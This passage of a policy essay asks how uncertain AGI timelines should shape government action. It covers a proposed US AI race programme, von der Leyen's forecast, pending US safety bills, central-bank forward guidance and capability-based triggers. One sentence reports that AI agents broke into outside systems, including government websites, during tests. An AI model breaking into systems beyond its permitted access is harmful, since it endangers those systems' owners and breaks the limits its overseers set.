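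Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, gave a reason for it that doesn't depend on a predicted date. He told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, and shouldn't rely on intelligence agencies to tell them if it is further ahead than they think. DeepSeek had just surprised them in this way. It is often sensible to prepare for events that nobody can date, such as earthquakes. But if a surprise is always possible, no evidence could show that the programme was unnecessary, and the same argument would have supported it in 2005.

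The case for racing needs more than the possibility of a surprise. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, breaks it into four claims:

- AI could give one country a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
- The United States could get it soon enough to justify the cost.
- Racing would still be the best policy after China and others had reacted.

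A timeline is most directly relevant to the third claim, which the recommendation assumes. If AGI were 20 years away, the government would buy computers that became obsolete long before then, and it would delay other military projects for little benefit by putting AI orders first. Kannegieter made a similar point about *Situational Awareness*. Leaders who think AGI is three years away can justify drastic measures such as nationalising AI companies or shutting out foreign researchers. If they have another decade, those measures could hold back the research and cooperation that would make AI safer.

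Private companies have since spent much of the money the programme might have provided. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, planned $53 billion over three years. He thought the United States would have a decisive advantage if computing power and AGI were all that mattered. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of Beijing's priorities. The commission's programme would therefore probably have added less than seemed likely in 2024, while still risking starting the race it was meant to win.

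### "Already next year"

In May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She didn't define human reasoning, give a probability, or state any condition.

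In November, 73 scientists asked the European Commission President to withdraw her statement on AI, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Their letter, which appears in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reports that the Commission, after a lengthy process, disclosed that it had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The scientists called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also wanted her to seek impartial evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

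Their criticism of how she reached the forecast has held up better than their claim that it was inaccurate. By September 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, so "approach human reasoning" now looks like an understatement, at least in mathematics. But a good result doesn't excuse the method, because all three men lead companies that gain when governments expect rapid progress, and the Commission could easily have asked other forecasters. Judging by the record of superforecasters and academic experts, those forecasters would probably have underestimated the pace of progress, but a wide range of dates would still have given officials more information than a single year did.

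The policy von der Leyen was defending depended little on when AI would reach human reasoning, and her argument for it would work just as well if that happened in 2040. She wanted a more flexible budget, since the EU had allocated 90% of the current one in advance. AI was one of her examples of why officials can't plan everything seven years ahead, along with storms, floods and heatwaves, whose timing nobody can predict. She also said that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

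Other European plans depend more on the forecast. In its AI Continent plan, the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence" (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*). The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. If AI progress slowed, some of the new capacity would still be useful for ordinary computing, but governments couldn't easily recover the money or undo the emissions.

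### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, American legislators were considering three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

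These powers depend mainly on what a model can do when the government tests it, so legislators don't have to agree on a date for AGI. They would also suit a long timeline fairly well. If dangerous capabilities took 20 years to appear, the regulator would rarely block anything, and the main downsides would be paying its staff, companies' paperwork and some delayed releases.

A short timeline is harder to cope with. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in early 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028, the year Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence. Legislators who share his forecast should want emergency powers in the meantime, while those who expect AGI in 2040 can reasonably take the time to write better rules.

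Much of the argument for acting now comes from AI companies. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, notes that industries don't usually ask for regulation or warn that their products could be catastrophic, and concludes that the debate over whether government should act ought to be over. It is odd that people in Brussels treat AI executives' statements as marketing while people in Washington treat them as a reason to regulate. Warnings deserve somewhat more trust than boasts because they can lead to costly rules. But they can also help the companies that give them, since big companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin small ones.

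Actual incidents are better evidence for the bills than any executive's forecast. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. A legislator can support testing because of those break-ins without having a view on whether AGI will arrive in 2028.

Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that same month. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think voters gave legislators a mandate to deal with AI. How long legislators take also matters. Baird wants a bipartisan commission to work out solutions, with some steps, such as placing independent reviewers inside companies, taken immediately. The 9/11 Commission, one of her precedents, took about 20 months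 to report. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress should act rather than the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. That is a strong reason for national rules, but the states have been quicker. Florida is already trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

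### Forecasts and promises

Central banks have long published forecasts that people act on. In August 2011 the US Federal Reserve said that economic conditions would probably justify exceptionally low interest rates until at least mid-2013. People who read this as a prediction that the economy would stay weak might spend less, while those who read it as a promise to keep loans cheap even if the economy recovered might spend more.

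Economists call such statements forward guidance. In 2012 Jeffrey Campbell and three colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago named the two readings Delphic and Odyssean. Delphic guidance, after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and the central bank's likely response. Odyssean guidance commits the central bank to a policy it may later be tempted to abandon, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

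Governments should also distinguish forecasts from commitments when they talk about AGI. "America will have AGI by 2030" could be a forecast or a promise to pay for it, and China has more reason to respond to a promise. The US-China commission recommended a commitment without publishing a forecast, while von der Leyen published a forecast without saying what she would do if it was wrong. A government could be clearer by estimating, for example, a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 if private investment keeps growing at its present rate, then saying separately which safety tests it will require and whether it intends to fund AGI itself. The Bank of England does something similar when it bases its inflation forecast on a stated path for interest rates.

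The comparison with central banks is limited because a central bank sets the interest rate it makes promises about, while no government can set the date of AGI. A government can credibly promise only its own actions, such as passing a law or cutting off funding.

Central banks also found it awkward to promise dates. The Federal Reserve said it expected to keep interest rates near zero until at least mid-2013, then moved the date to late 2014 and again to mid-2015. In December 2012 it replaced the date with conditions, saying rates would stay near zero at least while unemployment was above 6.5% and expected inflation was no higher than 2.5%. The Bank of England followed in August 2013, saying it wouldn't consider raising rates until unemployment fell to 7%, which it expected to take about three years. Unemployment fell that far within months, but wages and productivity were still weak, so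 the Bank dropped the 7% figure and didn't raise rates until November 2017.

### Acting on dates or on capabilities

An AI policy can also be tied to a condition, such as a model passing a certain test, instead of a date. The policy then takes effect sooner if progress is faster than expected, and later if it is slower. This is useful when forecasts influence investment, since a forecast that brought AGI forward would bring the policy forward too. People who disagree about timelines can also agree on such a policy. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 loses little by supporting strict rules for a capability they think is decades away.

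The Bank of England's experience shows that a test can be passed long before anyone expected and turn out not to mean what its designers thought. In 2022 a legislator might have chosen a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad as the sign that AI was about to transform the economy. AI reached that standard in July 2025, but most people's jobs changed little. The Bank had at least said that it would reconsider interest rates when unemployment reached 7%, not raise them automatically, and an AI law could likewise require a prompt review when its test is passed.

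A more serious objection is that a trigger may act too late. Suppose the government in the first example can wait, and prepare only when AI passes a test that it will certainly pass before AGI arrives and won't pass otherwise. Preparing still costs 10, but the government finishes in time only with probability *r*. Leaving out the 40 that AGI costs in any case, the expected cost of waiting is

*q* × (10 + 100(1 − *r*)),

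compared with 10 for preparing now. If *r* is 80%, waiting costs 30*q*. That is 6 if the probability of AGI is 20%, and 18 if it is 60%. The two advisers' disagreement now matters, because one forecast recommends waiting for the trigger and the other recommends preparing at once.

Setting a trigger early enough also requires a forecast. Suppose legislators think AI becomes dangerous when it can complete a month-long software task (about 167 working hours) 80% of the time, and they need 18 months to put a law into effect. If time horizons double every four months, as Wiblin reports, they will grow about 23-fold in those 18 months, so the trigger has to be about seven hours. METR's figure for Mythos in May 2026 was 3.1 hours, so on that trend AI would have reached the trigger around October. If AI research sped up and horizons doubled every two months, they would grow 512-fold in 18 months.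 The trigger would then have to be about 20 minutes, which Mythos had already far exceeded in May.

A trigger based on public information would come even later. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about three months when METR published its result. This delay is a good argument for placing evaluators inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act would. A trigger also fails if a company avoids the test, or if several capabilities arrive together and leave no time between the warning and the danger.

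Governments can reduce the delay by preparing the slow parts of a response in advance. A legislature could pass the law now, with its strictest rules taking effect only if the trigger is met. Bringing those rules into force might then take weeks instead of 18 months. Governments could also hire and train the inspectors now, because that is cheap and would be useful on almost any timeline. Expensive or irreversible steps can wait for stronger evidence.

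The same approach works for spending. In her budget speech, von der Leyen proposed paying out EU money in instalments as recipients met agreed objectives. Congress could fund an AGI programme the same way, so that a mistaken timeline would cost it one instalment instead of the whole budget. But a milestone such as "a model that can do the work of an AI researcher" would reward companies for speed even if they neglected safety, so Congress would need to attach safety tests to each payment.

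Dates remain better for work that takes a fixed number of years. An electricity company can't build a power line in the month after a model passes a test, and schools need several years to change what they teach. Planners in these fields have to use a timeline, though they can choose projects that would still be worth having if AGI came ten years late.
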